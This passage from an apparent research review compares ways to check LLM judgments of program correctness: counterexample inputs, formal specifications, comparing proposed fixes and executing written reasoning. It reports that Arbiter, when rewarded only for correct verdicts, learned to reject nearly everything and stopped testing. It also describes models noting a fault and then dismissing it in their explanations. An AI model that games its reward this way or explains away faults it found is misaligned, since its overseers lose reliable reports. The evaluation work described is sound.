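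Jin and Chen's counts don't show which side of the threshold their models were on. Overriding all 129 of Gemini's contradictory acceptances could correct all of them, or it could correct only about 16 and make 113 correct verdicts wrong. For Llama, overriding all 72 would make at least 25 correct verdicts wrong.

A reader may also miss a fault that the model mentions but dismisses. For instance, a reader that sees only Devstral's explanation of the one-byte overrun would probably find no disagreement with the verdict. One could tell the reader to list every fault mentioned and ignore the excuses, but some excuses are valid. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the model reasonably set aside the inputs 0 and 1 for a function that finds divisors. A reader that ignored this reasoning would flag the program for an input that the task doesn't include.

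A reader that also sees the code could check whether the stated fault exists. *Solver to System* (2026) tested a similar judge on scientific simulation code. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked for false claims about the code in the reasons other models gave when they correctly called it invalid. It agreed with a human expert on 18 of 20 cases, and in the other two it reported a false claim where the expert saw none. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of 70% to 97% for the agreement rate, and it includes no code that the models accepted. Such a reader has to analyze the program itself, so it can make the same mistakes as the first model.

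### Requiring an input that makes the program fail

To check a model's claim that a program has a fault, one can ask the model for a counterexample, an input on which the program gives a wrong result, and then run the program on it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on incorrect solutions to programming problems. The best agents found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the programs, although they could solve an estimated 48% of the problems.

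Current models do this far better. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,125 faulty programs from two collections of contest submissions. Without running any code, the best closed model found failing inputs for 81.5% of the programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 75.7%. One group of 1,046 programs had passed the contest site's standard tests before another user found a failing input, and the best model found one for 77% of those. The increase over the scores reported by Sinha and colleagues is very large, though it isn't an exact measure of progress because the programs differ.

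In this setup, the model reads the problem and the program, then submits a verdict, a diagnosis and a short script that prints one input. A separate system checks that the input is valid, runs the program on it, and compares the result with a reference solution's. The validity check matters because a correct program may fail on inputs the problem doesn't allow. *CodeHacker* (2026), which has an agent attack contest submissions, also counts only valid inputs.

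Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B rejected 88% of the 1,046 harder programs but broke only 11%. It seems to reject programs readily, whether or not it can find a bug. On the harder part of the other collection, where two thirds of the programs are faulty, its verdicts were right 64.6% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rejected everything.

Deng and colleagues trained the same model to produce better evidence and called the result Arbiter. When they first rewarded only correct verdicts, the model learned to favor rejection, which could earn a high reward because 85% of the training programs were faulty. It nearly stopped running tests, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final version, a correct rejection alone earns 5% of the full reward, and an input that breaks the program earns another 75%. With tools, this training raised the share of programs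 the model could break from 41% to 63%.

They also tested an extra penalty for accepting a faulty program. On 210 correct and 420 faulty programs, the penalty reduced false acceptances from about 46 to 31 but raised false rejections from about 49 to 78. They left it out of the final version.

#### Why a counterexample settles a dismissed fault

A model usually dismisses a fault by arguing that it can't happen or doesn't matter. Running the code once can disprove the first argument. For example, the character-deleting function from the study by Gu and colleagues crashes on "abcde" and "ae", whatever a model argues about `replace`.

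Running the code can't show whether a failure matters unless the expected result is clear. Contest problems have a reference solution, but code reviews usually don't. For many of the patches Shen and colleagues studied, a failing test would show that the patch lacks some behavior, but the developer would still have to decide whether the issue required it. A concrete input makes this decision easier because the developer can look at one result instead of judging a paragraph of reasoning.

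Some faults are also hard to demonstrate with an ordinary run. The one-byte overrun may cause no visible problem, so the test needs a tool that monitors memory access. A data race depends on the timing of threads and may not appear in a given run. An endless loop never produces a wrong output. However, if the loop reads no new input, a repeated state proves that it will never end, as when the variable in the unsigned loop returns to 5.

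A formal specification can replace the reference solution. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a model reads a Python program and proposes a violating input, and proof tools then try to prove that the program violates its specification on that input. The system also checks that the inputs it assumes are possible, because a prover can derive any conclusion from an impossible assumption. Another version uses CBMC, which searches for a violating execution within a fixed number of loop iterations. If CBMC finds none, the system gives no verdict rather than declaring the program correct.

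Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a program is correct. Arbiter found a working counterexample for 72% of its correct diagnoses, according to an audit in which three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses by hand. A rule that accepts a program whenever no counterexample is found would therefore ignore the other 28%.

Even so, the rule would do better than simple overriding in the example with 1,000 accepted programs. If the model could demonstrate 72% of the 40 real faults, the rule would correct about 29 verdicts and leave 71 wrong. It would not overturn any correct verdicts, however often the model invented faults, because a correct program can't fail a valid test.

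However, Arbiter was not built for this use. It submits no input when its verdict is "accepted", so if its explanation mentions a fault in a program it accepts, the fault goes untested. To catch contradictory acceptances, a system would have to request a counterexample for every fault in the explanation, whatever the verdict.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation and human work. In one training comparison, Arbiter's median response was about 17,200 tokens over ten rounds of tool use. A penalty on length reduced this to 12,900 tokens and seven rounds, but the share of programs Arbiter broke also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%. Deng and colleagues hired experienced programmers to write the legality checks for one of the collections. Finding failures also doesn't always lead to better code. When small models tried to falsify their own programs in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through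 Expression* (2026), their accuracy didn't improve.

### Treating the fix as separate evidence

In *RepoDebug*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) inserted bugs into source files in eight programming languages and asked ten models for the type of bug, its line number and a corrected line. They observed that models sometimes gave the wrong type or line but still wrote the right correction.

In the paper's example, the bug is on line 270 of a Rust file, where the correct code is `let mut result = None;`. GPT-4o wrote this line correctly but got both the bug's location and its type wrong. It placed the bug at line 485 and answered type 1, a single equals sign in a comparison, while the benchmark's label is type 2, a double equals sign in an assignment. The paper credits GPT-4o with the right bug type, but this seems to be a mistake.

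Applying this fix automatically would overwrite line 485 and leave the bug in place. The fix is useful only to someone who notices where the line belongs. The paper's repair scores don't show how often this happens either, because they count a correction only if the model also located the faulty line. The evidence for correct fixes beside wrong descriptions therefore comes only from reading examples, and the models that produced them are now old. More than half of the inserted bugs were syntax errors, which a compiler would catch anyway.

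The models also often "fixed" lines that had no bug, so a proposed fix is weak evidence until someone runs it. Running it can expose a bug that the explanation omits. If the model in the divisor example had proposed returning 1 at the end of the function, running both versions and comparing their outputs would have shown that they also differ for prime numbers, which its explanation omitted.

Unlike Jin and Chen's filter, this comparison could cover accepted code if the prompt asked for a fix to every fault mentioned. A difference between the two versions shows that the fix changed something but, as Deng and colleagues point out, not which version is wrong. The expected result still has to come from a reference solution, a specification or a person.

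Experiments with Arbiter also suggest that diagnoses and counterexamples are useful for different purposes. Two models had up to eight attempts to improve a program, using Arbiter's verdict and either its diagnosis or its counterexample script. The diagnosis led to higher scores than the script did in five of six comparisons, and adding the script to the diagnosis did not consistently help. The diagnoses were useful for repair even though Arbiter's training had never rewarded correct ones and only the counterexamples could be checked automatically.

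### Running the reasoning itself

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tested the written reasoning of LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model, on math word problems rather than code reviews. Hegde converted the arithmetic in each solution into a small program, changed one number in the question, and compared the program's result with the model's answer to the changed question. When the two agreed, the original answer was right 61% of the time, compared with 32% overall. But they also disagreed for 46% of the correct solutions. The 988 tests took about 4.3 hours on one graphics processor and did not significantly improve accuracy.

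Hegde's explanation for this also applies to code review. Suppose a system asks the model to try again whenever it flags an answer. If a retry corrects a share $R$ of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a share $D$ of the flagged right ones, retrying helps only if the share of flagged answers that are wrong exceeds

$$\frac{D}{R + D}.$$

For LLaMA-2-7B, another detector, which looked for signs of error in the written solution, flagged 540 answers. Retries corrected 12.3% of the wrong ones but made 74.6% of the right ones wrong, so retrying would raise accuracy only if more than 85.9% of the flagged answers were wrong. The share was 87.6%, and the retries produced a net gain of only 8 correct answers across 1,319 questions.

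Overriding a yes-or-no verdict always corrects a wrong one and always makes a correct one wrong, so $R = D = 1$ and the threshold is one half, as in the second-reader example. Asking the model to review the code again could have a higher or lower threshold, depending on how often the model abandons a correct verdict and how often it corrects a wrong one.
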